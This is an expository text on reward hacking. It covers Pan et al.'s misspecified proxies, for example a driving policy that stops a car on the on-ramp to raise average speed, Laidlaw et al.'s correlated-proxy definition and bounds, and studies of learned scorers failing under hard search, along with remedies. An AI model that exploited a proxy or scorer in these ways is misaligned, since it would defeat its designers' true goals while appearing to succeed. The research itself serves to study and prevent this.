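A hackable proxy does damage only if optimization finds the harmful policies. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often this happens. They wrote nine proxies by hand for four simulated tasks: driving on a highway, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, playing an Atari game and dosing insulin. They trained policies on each proxy, then evaluated them with a second hand-written reward that stood for the true one. Once trained, the policies ran without a scorer.

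"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" distinguishes three kinds of mismatch between a proxy and the intended goal. A proxy has the wrong weights if it contains the right goals in the wrong proportion, such as penalizing hard acceleration too lightly. It has the wrong concept if it measures something different from what people care about, such as average speed instead of commuting time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push traffic jams onto local streets.

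To make the optimization stronger, the team enlarged the policy networks, in some tasks by a factor of up to 10,000.

| Mismatch | Proxies tested | True reward fell with larger networks | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the nine proxies led to misaligned behavior, four of them abruptly. Nine cases are too few to show which kind of mismatch is most dangerous. The count also depends on how optimization increases. In the Atari game, a proxy that penalized jerky movement too lightly caused no problems as the networks grew, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

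In the clearest case, a learned policy drives a car on a highway on-ramp among simulated human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use the average speed of all cars as the proxy. Small networks merge the car, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. For example, with 18 cars on the highway and two on the ramp, the average speed is 25 meters per second if the ramp cars merge and every car drives at 25. If the two ramp cars stand still and the others can therefore drive at 30, the average rises to 27, even though the two stopped cars never arrive.

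Once the network passed a certain size, the policy switched abruptly from merging to blocking, the proxy reward rose sharply, and the true reward collapsed. Tests on smaller networks alone would not have revealed the problem, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect such policies automatically, with uneven success. When they let the policy set the car's acceleration in smaller increments, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Better hardware can therefore give a controller more ways to exploit a bad proxy.

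In the insulin case, a policy reads the blood sugar of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes and chooses a dose. The proxy was the patient's health risk. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, because some patients cannot afford the safest option. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Treatment became more expensive overall, so the larger network used more than that for each visit it prevented. This is misalignment by the designers' chosen standard, although many patients would consider it better care.

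Such failures also occur with proxies that correlate with the true reward. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two rewards over 30 simulated runs, once for a policy at the beginning of training and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even for policies that hacked the proxy. Only average speed on the merging highway correlated negatively with the true reward.

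### Measuring against a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found the opposite correlation on the same kind of highway. Under a policy that imitated ordinary human driving, higher average speed went with shorter commutes. The two results are compatible because the correlation between rewards depends on whose behavior generates the data. Speed is a good sign of smooth traffic while people drive as usual. Hardly any human driver stops on a ramp forever, so nobody watching normal traffic would notice the flaw.

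Laidlaw and colleagues built their definition on this observation, with the base policy as the reference behavior. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let *R* be the true reward for a state and action, with average *J*(π_base) and standard deviation σ under the base policy, and let hats mark the same quantities for the proxy. The correlation is

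$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\hat{R} - \hat{J}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\hat{\sigma}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma}\right]$$

and it must be greater than zero. Here *J* is a discounted average per step instead of a sum, which puts it on the same scale as σ. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, that is, when *J*(π) < *J*(π_base).

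The correlation requirement excludes cases that nobody would call hacking. If an engineer enters the true reward with the wrong sign, optimization will make things worse, but the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy. However, the definition accepts any positive correlation, even one of 0.05.

Learned rewards also fit the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behavior is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward on that behavior is at least 1 − ε. An error of 20% of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8. The guarantee does not cover behavior that the base policy never shows.

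It makes sense to add one condition, which is that the proxy return must actually have risen:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) > \hat{J}(\pi_{\text{base}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

An optimized policy counts as hacking only if it scores higher than the reference policy on the proxy and lower on the true objective. If a lower true score were enough, a policy that failed to learn anything would also count. These two conditions are the inequalities of Skalse and colleagues, applied to a single pair of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the strict definition in the same way, comparing only the optimized policy and the reference policy. The test is then whether this controller is worse than the one it replaced, rather than whether the proxy could ever mislead.

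The definition also applies to a scorer that runs at decision time. The base policy is then what the machine would do without the search. For a robot that ranks 16 suggested actions, the base policy is to carry out one of them without ranking them.

### How much the correlation guarantees

An optimizer that stays close to the base policy cannot do much damage, because the correlation still holds there. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the true improvement:

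$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat{J}(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\hat{\sigma}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved. If μ(*s*, *a*) is the share of its time that a policy spends in state *s* taking action *a*, with later steps discounted, then

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

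If the new policy visits only a set of situations that took up half of the base policy's time, in the same relative proportions, the divergence is 1. If those situations took up a fifth of the time, it is 4, and if they took up a hundredth, it is 99.

With both rewards on a standard scale, the proof splits the proxy into ρ times the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder's variance under the base policy is 1 − ρ². When the policy moves by a given χ², the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the rise in the remainder's average to the square root in the formula. Any further increase in the proxy must come from the true reward.

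If the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, the square root of 1 − ρ² is 0.6. If optimization has raised the proxy by one standard deviation at a divergence of 1, the true reward must have improved by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the same gain in the proxy no longer guarantees that the true reward improved.

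Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, later derived a tighter bound. They calculated the worst result over all true rewards that have the given correlation with the proxy. If *g* is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true improvement is at least

$$\rho\,g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

| Divergence χ² | Share of the base policy's time that the new policy keeps | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound of Liu and colleagues |
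|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| 2 | 1/3 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 1/5 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The tighter bound guarantees more when the divergence is small. Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, *g*²/(1 − ρ²), or 2.78 in this example, so the tighter bound does not show any additional policy to be safe. If the correlation is only 0.3, the guarantee for a gain of one standard deviation ends at a divergence of 1.10. No policy can achieve that gain with a divergence below 1, so the guarantee covers only divergences between 1 and 1.10.

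A negative bound means that the policy would do worse than the base policy under at least one possible true reward consistent with the measured correlation. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward can't rule out that possibility, but the bound doesn't prove that the policy is hacking the proxy.

Neither bound holds for a policy that enters situations the base policy never visits. The correlation gives no information about those situations, and Liu and colleagues note that the true reward there could be arbitrarily low. This is a serious limitation for a robot whose base policy comes from a few hours of careful demonstrations. If the arm never reached behind a cabinet in those demonstrations, nobody has compared the score with the outcome there. A planner also cannot calculate, within one control period, how often it will visit each situation in the long run, so it needs a separate bound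 for the plans it is comparing.

### Penalties in traffic and glucose control

The bound motivates a training method that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty on the square root of the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues tried it in five simulated settings, including highway merging and insulin dosing. The base policy imitated the Intelligent Driver Model for highway merging and a conventional feedback controller for insulin dosing. Both tasks had hand-written rewards, which the team used only in training.

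They reversed the roles in the insulin task. The true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin.

| Training method | True return, traffic (thousands) | True return, insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on changed actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty on changed visiting frequencies | −1.15 | −47.6 |
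| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

The figures are medians of five training runs, and values closer to zero are better. Policies trained on the proxy alone performed very badly in both tasks. With the penalty on visiting frequencies, policies trained on the same proxies closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. A flawed proxy can therefore be very useful if training keeps the policy close to situations the base policy encounters.

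The penalty in the third row compares only the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. This kind of penalty is common in language model training, but it brought no improvement in the insulin task. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step can look almost identical to it by this comparison, while the patient's blood sugar climbs far above the healthy range. Small differences in action add up in any physical system with inertia or storage, such as a moving arm, a warm building or a human body. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement.

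These results are better than an engineer could expect in practice, because the table shows only the best of several penalty strengths. As Liu and colleagues object, the team picked that one by looking at the true reward. Of the seven strengths tried for the penalty on visiting frequencies, four produced a better policy than the base policy in traffic, and three did in insulin dosing. When the penalty was too weak, the traffic policy went back to reward hacking, with a true return of around −54,000 or worse.

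The software also has to estimate the visiting frequencies, using a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behavior. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so some policies still spent time in situations the base policy never visits. Training the network more reduced this. They also trained policies directly against the worst true reward that fits the correlation. These policies had the best worst-case returns, as expected since the method optimizes for them, and remained competitive on the actual true reward.

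### Failures that look like reward hacking

When a robot gets a high score but leaves the drawer shut, the fault may lie in the reward model or elsewhere in the system. The dynamics model may have predicted the wrong result, the search may have failed to find good plans, or a camera may have produced a misleading image. Each cause needs a different fix, and more preference labels will not correct a dynamics model's bad predictions.

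The two inequalities can separate most of these cases if engineers calculate the proxy return from what actually happened rather than from the controller's predictions. After a failed attempt, they can run the reward model on the recording of the real result.

| Cause | Score of the predicted result | Score of the recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model overrates the behavior | High | High |
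| Dynamics model is wrong | High | Low |
| Optimizer is too weak | Low | Low |
| Sensor is faulty | High | High, but low with a correct sensor |

If the planner predicted a score of 0.9 and the recording of the closed drawer also gets 0.9, the reward model is at fault. If the recording gets 0.2, the reward model rated the failure correctly and the dynamics model gave the planner a wrong prediction. Several causes can occur together.

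*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* separately defines failures caused by errors in the dynamics model. With the reward held fixed, a learned model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the learned dynamics but lower under the real dynamics. The paper proves that every such case has a counterpart in reward hacking, in which some wrong reward, combined with the correct dynamics, reverses the ranking of the same two policies. However, not every case of reward hacking has a counterpart in model error. If a reward depends only on which button the robot presses, no error in predicting the consequences can change the ranking, but rewarding the wrong button can.

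Exploitation of a dynamics model is also harder to rule out than reward hacking. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable reward nearly always exists, but a useful unexploitable dynamics model may not. The paper instead gives a limited planning horizon within which the damage from a wrong model stays below a chosen tolerance.

Whether an error lies in the reward or in the dynamics can depend on whether the environment is the task itself or a simulator of a real system. In the Atari game, some of Pan and colleagues' policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, earning a high reward for surviving without shooting. This is reward hacking if the game itself is the task, but if the game were a simulator for training a real aircraft, the policy would have exploited a wrong dynamics model, because real planes do not freeze in midair.

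A weak optimizer leaves both the score and the outcome poor, as may have happened in the insulin experiments. The strongest penalty on visiting frequencies should have kept the policy close to the base policy, but the true return fell to −113,300, well below the base policy's −72,600. This is reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, since the policy was optimized for a proxy and did worse than the base policy. But a policy under so strong a penalty has little freedom to pursue the proxy, so unstable training seems a more likely explanation. The proxy return would help to settle the matter, but they report only true returns for the different penalty strengths.

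Sensor faults are the least clear-cut case. A fault that adds the same amount to every plan's score changes no decision, but the optimizer can exploit one that appears only in certain places. Laidlaw and colleagues simulate a small world where a robot waters tomatoes, and all the tomatoes look watered when the robot stands in a particular spot. A policy trained with this fault went to that spot and earned a true return of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the base policy.

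Skalse and colleagues cite a similar case in which a learned reward model wrongly rewarded a robot in training for placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Some researchers use the term "reward tampering" for cases where a machine interferes with the process that produces its reward. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the distinction imprecise.

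### Better than a bad reference

Suppose a base policy earns a true return of 10. Early in training, the optimized policy reaches 16, but its true return then falls to 12 while the proxy keeps rising. Training has gone too far, and under the strict definition the proxy is hackable because it scores the later policy above the better, earlier one. But if hacking means doing worse than the base policy, none has occurred, because 12 is still more than 10.

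Both answers are useful. Comparing the optimized controller with the old one helps in deciding whether to switch it on, while comparing it with the best earlier version from training helps in deciding when to stop training. By the second standard, the last part of the training was reward hacking. A claim that a controller "hacks its reward" is therefore incomplete without the reference used for comparison.

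The comparison also needs enough trials to show whether a difference in success rate is real. V-GPS raises the score at each decision by picking the highest-scoring action, but the physical arm succeeded less often with it. That would count as reward hacking if the drop were real, but a gap of two trials is too small to tell.

A poor base policy makes the test too easy. If a robot used to break three glasses in ten and now breaks two, it passes, even if the reward model gives it credit for the broken ones. Laidlaw and colleagues quantify the benefit of starting from a good policy. If the base policy's return is within a certain distance of the best possible return, the optimized policy's return is within that distance minus the improvement their bound guarantees. If the guaranteed improvement is negative, this limit is larger than the original distance. A bad base policy offers no such assurance,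 and the proxy's correlation with the true reward under that policy describes only bad behavior.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a baseline that doesn't depend on the quality of an earlier controller. They compare a machine's result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, and call any worse result detrimental. A robot that breaks fewer glasses than its predecessor may still be detrimental by this standard, because even fewer might have broken without a robot.

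Marklund and colleagues wrote the definition with highly capable AI systems in mind, so they also needed to separate accidents from catastrophes. A robot that knocks over a vase has done only slightly worse than no robot. To measure how much worse a machine does, they add a much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The further a machine's performance falls from the no-machine reference point toward this lower one, the more it has undone of what people had already achieved.

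The "no machine" standard needs a precise meaning, and it is not always the stricter one. On the highway, it means ordinary human drivers, who are nearly the same as the base policy that Laidlaw and colleagues used. For an insulin pump, it could mean that the patient goes back to injections, or that the pump fails unnoticed and the patient gets no insulin. Almost any controller is better than no insulin, even one that saves money at the expense of the patient's health.

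## Why stronger search against a learned score can lower the true result

A planner searches harder when it compares more plans or puts more weight on those with the highest scores. With an accurate scorer, harder search usually finds better plans. But a learned scorer overrates some plans, and harder search also finds more of these. In November 2026, Bakshi and Bose measured which effect is larger in five simulated tasks, using a learned scorer to rank plans at every decision. In four of the tasks, hard search gave worse results than gentle search. In the worst case, the true return fell 76% below that of the base policy.

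### Why the winning plan disappoints

Suppose 16 plans are equally good, and a scorer's errors on them are independent and follow a bell curve. On average, the plan with the highest score is then overrated by 1.8 standard deviations of the error. With 256 plans, it is overrated by 2.8. This happens even if the scorer is right on average across all the plans, because the planner picks the one with the highest score. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

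A result can be disappointing even when the search did no harm. In the example, any other plan would have done equally well. If the plans differ in value, and their values and errors follow independent bell curves, comparing more plans still improves the true result, though by less than the scores suggest. The improvement is slow. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations for the expected best of *N* draws from a bell curve. Going from 16 draws to 256 adds about one standard deviation.

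Harder search lowers the true return when the scorer's largest errors are on the plans it scores highest. Suppose five plans have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and true returns of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2. Choosing at random from all five gives an average true return of 2.4. Choosing at random from the two highest-scoring plans raises the average to 3, but always taking the top plan lowers it to 2. Scores and true returns have a correlation of 0.55 across the five plans, even though the top two are in the wrong order.

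Bakshi and Bose prove a general version of this for the exponential weights of MPPI, a planner that averages many random plans. Lowering the temperature raises the average true return of the favored plans as long as scores and true returns correlate positively under the planner's current weights, and lowers it once that correlation turns negative.

Rare but very large errors are therefore especially dangerous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a theoretical paper on language models, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso examined a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original behavior. They found that the penalty works if the chance of an error shrinks fast enough with its size, but not if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones remain fairly likely.

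### Planning in the true simulator

A robot that plans with a learned score may also fail because of a bad dynamics model or a faulty sensor. Bakshi and Bose ruled out these causes by having the planner predict each plan's outcome in the same simulator in which the robot then moved. They also repeated the tests with the simulator's true reward in place of the learned score. Any difference between the two sets of results must come from the learned score.

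Two of the five tasks involve walking robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In the other three, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. The planner weights 256 noisy copies of the base policy's 20-step plan. The temperature is 3 for gentle search and 0.01 for hard search.

For the walking robots, Bakshi and Bose trained the scorers on 2,000 crowd-sourced clip comparisons per task, which agree with the true ranking 73% of the time for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For the arm, a program generated up to 2,000 comparisons per task, with some random errors. Bakshi and Bose also compared clips themselves, without seeing the true returns. One of them judged 300 pairs for the drawer task and answered "can't tell" for 55. The other 245 answers agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time.

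### What harder search did

| Task and labels | Base policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
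| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

On HalfCheetah, gentle search with the learned scorer improved on the base policy, but switching to hard search cut the average true return from 480 to 262. With the perfect scorer, the same switch raised it from 884 to 980. Each average is over 10 or 20 runs.

The most striking failure came from the scorer trained on the 300 human labels for the drawer. Bakshi and Bose kept a tenth of each label set out of training, and this scorer agreed with 97% of its held-out labels, the highest held-out accuracy in the study. But when hard search used this scorer, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, while the base policy opened it in all 10 of its runs.

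More labels helped in the drawer task but not in the plate task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but lowered the plate return from 977 to 319. Planning with the cross-entropy method, a stronger optimizer, made the results worse. It performed best of all with the perfect scorer but never succeeded at sliding the plate with the learned scorer.

The effect also appeared when a learned dynamics model replaced the simulator, and when the scorer worked from camera images. The image-based scorer had a held-out accuracy of 0.87, almost the same as the 0.88 of the scorer that read the state directly, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

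Hard search helped on the window task, raising the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392 regardless of the number of labels. On Hopper, harder search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the perfect scorer, because the falls happen beyond the planning horizon. Most of the loss on Hopper is therefore not evidence against the learned scorer.

A planner with a short horizon can do better with a suitable learned cost than with the true one. In a driving scenario in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (2021), a car approaches a slower one that will move into one of two lanes. The planner does not account for its ability to choose again once the other car has committed to a lane. With a cost learned to make up for this, the car kept its speed, waited and then took the free lane. Its true cost was 49% lower than when it planned with the true cost directly.

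### How much of the apparent gain is guaranteed

Bakshi and Bose derived a limit on how much of an apparent improvement can come from the scorer's errors. Let *w*ₖ be the weight of plan *k*, with all weights summing to 1. Without any search, each of the *N* plans has a weight of 1/*N*. The apparent gain from search is the change in the weighted average score, and the true gain is the change in the weighted average true return:

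$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(w_k - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)\hat{J}_k, \qquad \Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(w_k - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)J_k$$

Let *e*ₖ be the scorer's error on plan *k*, the score minus the true return, and let ē be the average error. Subtracting the two gains leaves only the errors. The weight changes sum to zero, so taking away the average error makes no difference:

$$\hat{\Delta} - \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(N w_k - 1)(e_k - \bar{e})$$

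The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that an average of products can't exceed the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. Therefore

$$|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta| \le \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(N w_k - 1)^2}$$

The first factor, σₑ, is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the candidate plans at one moment, or the error spread. An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change σₑ. The second factor, *s*, measures how far the planner has moved from equal weights. It is the square root of the chi-squared divergence in the bound for correlated proxies, but here it compares only the current plans, so a controller can calculate it at every step.

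If the planner splits all the weight equally among the best *k* plans, the distance is √(*N*/*k* − 1). Suppose there are 256 plans, their scores follow a bell curve, and the spread of the errors is half the spread of the scores. The guaranteed gain, measured here in standard deviations of the score, is the apparent gain minus the largest possible effect of the errors.

| Plans that share the weight | Apparent gain | Distance *s* | Guaranteed gain |
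|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 0.80 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Best 64 | 1.27 | 1.7 | +0.4 |
| Best 16 | 1.95 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Best 1 | 2.83 | 16.0 | −5.2 |

Using the best half of the plans guarantees an improvement of about 0.3. Picking the single best plan gives the largest apparent gain, but the true result could be 5.2 standard deviations worse than with no search. With 1,024 plans, the guarantee for the single best falls to −12.7, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of plans while the best score rises far more slowly.

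The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors fall on exactly the plans the planner favors. Typical results are much better. If the spread of the errors is half the spread of the scores, the correlation between scores and true returns is 0.87, and if both follow bell curves, picking the top plan improves the true result on average. But a controller makes 150 decisions in one drawer episode, and a single very bad decision may ruin the episode.

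The best guarantee comes from weights that rise in proportion to how far a score exceeds a threshold *c*, with no weight for plans below it:

$$N w_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat{J}_k - c}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \lambda\, s = \sigma_e$$

The second equation sets the temperature λ, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 then determines *c*. In the example, about 40% of the plans keep some weight, and the guaranteed gain is 0.53. If the error spread is as large as the spread of the scores, no choice of weights guarantees any gain, and the safest course is not to search. In other words, a gain is guaranteed only if scores and true returns correlate positively across the candidate plans.

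Bakshi and Bose checked this rule at 2,042 simulated states, using the true error spread. The rule never did worse than equal weights, and its average gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations, depending on the task and labels. Standard MPPI with hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations.

### Good test results, poor rankings

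The formula depends on how well the scorer ranks the planner's own candidates, while held-out accuracy measures how well it ranks recorded clips. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the candidate plans. On Hopper, the scorer's step-by-step rewards correlated at only 0.08 with the true rewards in the labeled data, yet its scores for candidate plans correlated at 0.66 with their true returns.

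The correlation across candidates also predicts whether a little search will help. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. With 256 plans, *d* can't exceed 2.35. For small *d*, the true gain is approximately √2 times the correlation, times the standard deviation of the true returns, times *d*. This prediction was within 6% of the measured value in 11 of 13 settings. With harder search, the gain followed a curve that bends downward. The true return peaked when *d* was about 1 for the walking robots, fell from the start for the drawer and the plate, and kept rising for the window.

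A planner of this kind generates candidates by randomly altering the base policy's plan. In most tasks, this noise alone lowered true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and the learned scorers recovered only part of the loss by picking the better candidates. On the window task, the noise lowered true return by only 0.33 standard deviations and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0, so search helped there.

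The 55 pairs that the human labeler couldn't rank seem to explain the failure on the drawer. Bakshi and Bose relabeled all 300 pairs by true return and trained a new scorer, and hard search then opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Hard search did equally well when they left out 55 random pairs. When they left out the 55 undecided pairs instead, it never opened the drawer, even though all the remaining pairs were ranked correctly.

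The undecided pairs were probably the ones most like the planner's choices, because the planner compares 256 variations of one movement, while the clips a person compares may look very different. A scorer can learn from clear-cut pairs that a hand near the drawer is better than a hand far away. To open the drawer, the planner also needs the scorer to rate touching the handle above stopping just short of it. Held-out tests on clear-cut pairs do not show whether the scorer has learned this.

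### Two ways for a search to go wrong

Bakshi and Bose also used the learned scorer to rate the episodes the robot had carried out. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, harder search raised these scores while the true return fell. In one recording, the planner lifted the arm's hand into a corner of the workspace that the training data didn't cover and held it there, because the scorer overrated that position.

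On the plate task, and with the human labels, the scores of the executed episodes fell along with the true return. At each step the planner chose a high-scoring plan but carried out only the first action before choosing again from a new position, so the later actions that had earned the high score never took place as planned. In one recording, the arm pulled back about 10 centimeters in front of the handle without touching it. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step, though they haven't proved that this is the mechanism.

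If gentle search is the reference behavior, only the first pattern counts as reward hacking, which requires the proxy score to rise while the true return falls. The second pattern is still a failure caused by optimizing a learned score. An engineer who tracks the scores of completed episodes could notice the second pattern, but in the first, those scores would improve.

The researchers calculated how much of the loss came from choosing the wrong plans. Over a drawer episode, the true gains from selection totaled +632 with the perfect scorer, −151 with 500 synthetic labels and −373 with the human labels. On the plate task, selection gains stayed positive even with the learned scorer. The loss there came from the 20-step planning horizon, because actions that helped within it left the robot worse off for the rest of the episode.

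Scores that are too optimistic don't always mean that a planner is exploiting errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners, including a gradient-based one, on a simulated navigation task. The value model was optimistic by design, and all the planners predicted higher returns than they received. With ten-step plans, the excess was between 2.05 and 2.19 for every planner, so there was no sign that the gradient-based one exploited the model more than random sampling did.

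### Comparing the fixes

Bakshi and Bose tried several changes to the planner. The first, an ensemble, averages the scores of five networks trained on the same labels. A cautious version of the ensemble subtracts one standard deviation from that average to penalize disagreement among the networks. The cooling-plant controller BCOOLER also penalizes disagreement. A third change replaces MPPI's exponential weights with thresholded chi-squared weights at a fixed temperature. The calibrated rule uses the same chi-squared weights but sets the temperature from the estimated error spread.

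| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, one scorer | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Chi-squared weights, one scorer | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Chi-squared weights, ensemble average | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
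| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

With synthetic labels, the cautious ensemble restored most of the lost return on the drawer task, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. In that case, the planner was reaching unfamiliar states, where the scorers tended to disagree. With human labels, the five scorers agreed on the wrong plans, so the penalty had little effect. Across the study, disagreement underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

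A theoretical paper, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), explains why adding more scorers can't solve the problem of stronger search lowering the true result. Averaging the scores removes errors that differ between scorers but keeps those that all scorers share. Engineers need information from outside the ensemble to estimate how large the shared errors are.

The calibrated rule gets this information from 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans. Someone ranks each pair, and *c* is the share of pairs on which the scorer agrees. If scores and true returns follow bell curves, the correlation between them is

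$$\hat{\rho} = \sin\left(\pi\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

and the error spread is √(1 − ρ̂²) times the spread of the scores. If the scorer agrees on 83 of the 100 pairs, the correlation is about 0.86 and the error spread is about half the score spread, as in the example with 256 plans. If it agrees on only 50, the correlation is zero and the controller doesn't search.

This was the safest fix in the study. The controller kept 94% of the base policy's return on the drawer with synthetic labels and 86% on the plate, and every run succeeded on both. With the human labels, it did not search. However, it did no better than the base policy alone in four of the five columns, and on the window task its caution reduced the benefit of search. It does avoid severe losses without requiring anyone to know beforehand whether search will help.

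The results in the table also depend on an ideal judge, because the researchers ranked the 100 pairs by true return. When the person who had labeled the training clips ranked the pairs instead, the controller relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the controller barely searched and opened the drawer every time. Both people had called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the remaining pairs were the easy ones, which made the scorer look more accurate than it was. Correcting for the ties raised the first person's result to 10 out of 10. Ranking more pairs would not reveal a mistake that the judge and the scorer share.

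Collecting labels on states the planner reaches was the most effective remedy on the drawer task, the only task on which Bakshi and Bose tried it. They trained a scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, let the planner search with it, and labeled 250 more pairs from the resulting episodes, which corrected the scorer on the states that search had led to. Hard search then reached a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels were ordinary. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, more than the base policy achieved and about as good as with 2,000 ordinary labels.

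Another option is to restrict the candidates. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) uses a policy that turns random noise into actions resembling recorded behavior, and searches over the noise instead of the actions. The planner can then choose only among actions the policy might produce anyway. Across 17 simulated datasets, the average success rate was 63.2%, compared with 32.9% for the strongest method without planning. The method scored candidates with a value function learned from the same recordings and planned with a dynamics model that predicted future states poorly.

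All of Bakshi and Bose's results come from simulations with small networks. The two researchers supplied the human labels themselves, for two tasks, and most of the figures are averages of only 10 runs. The mathematical guarantee covers the choice among candidate plans at each step, but not losses beyond the planning horizon, which caused the failure on the plate task.

### Choosing the best of N actions

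Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-*N* selection among noisy copies of the base policy's action. On the drawer task, a single noisy action at each step gave a true return of 755. Picking the best of 16 with a verifier trained on 500 comparisons lowered this to 530, and on the plate task the return fell from 878 to 375. When the verifier was trained on 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single noisy action for every *N* they tried.

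*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 60 simulated tasks that combine a goal with safety constraints, such as keeping clear of a person's hand. The team wrote the score by hand and used it at each decision. The verifier predicted the next five steps of each candidate in a simulator. The team added errors to this simulator, so the mistakes came from wrong predictions, not from a learned reward.

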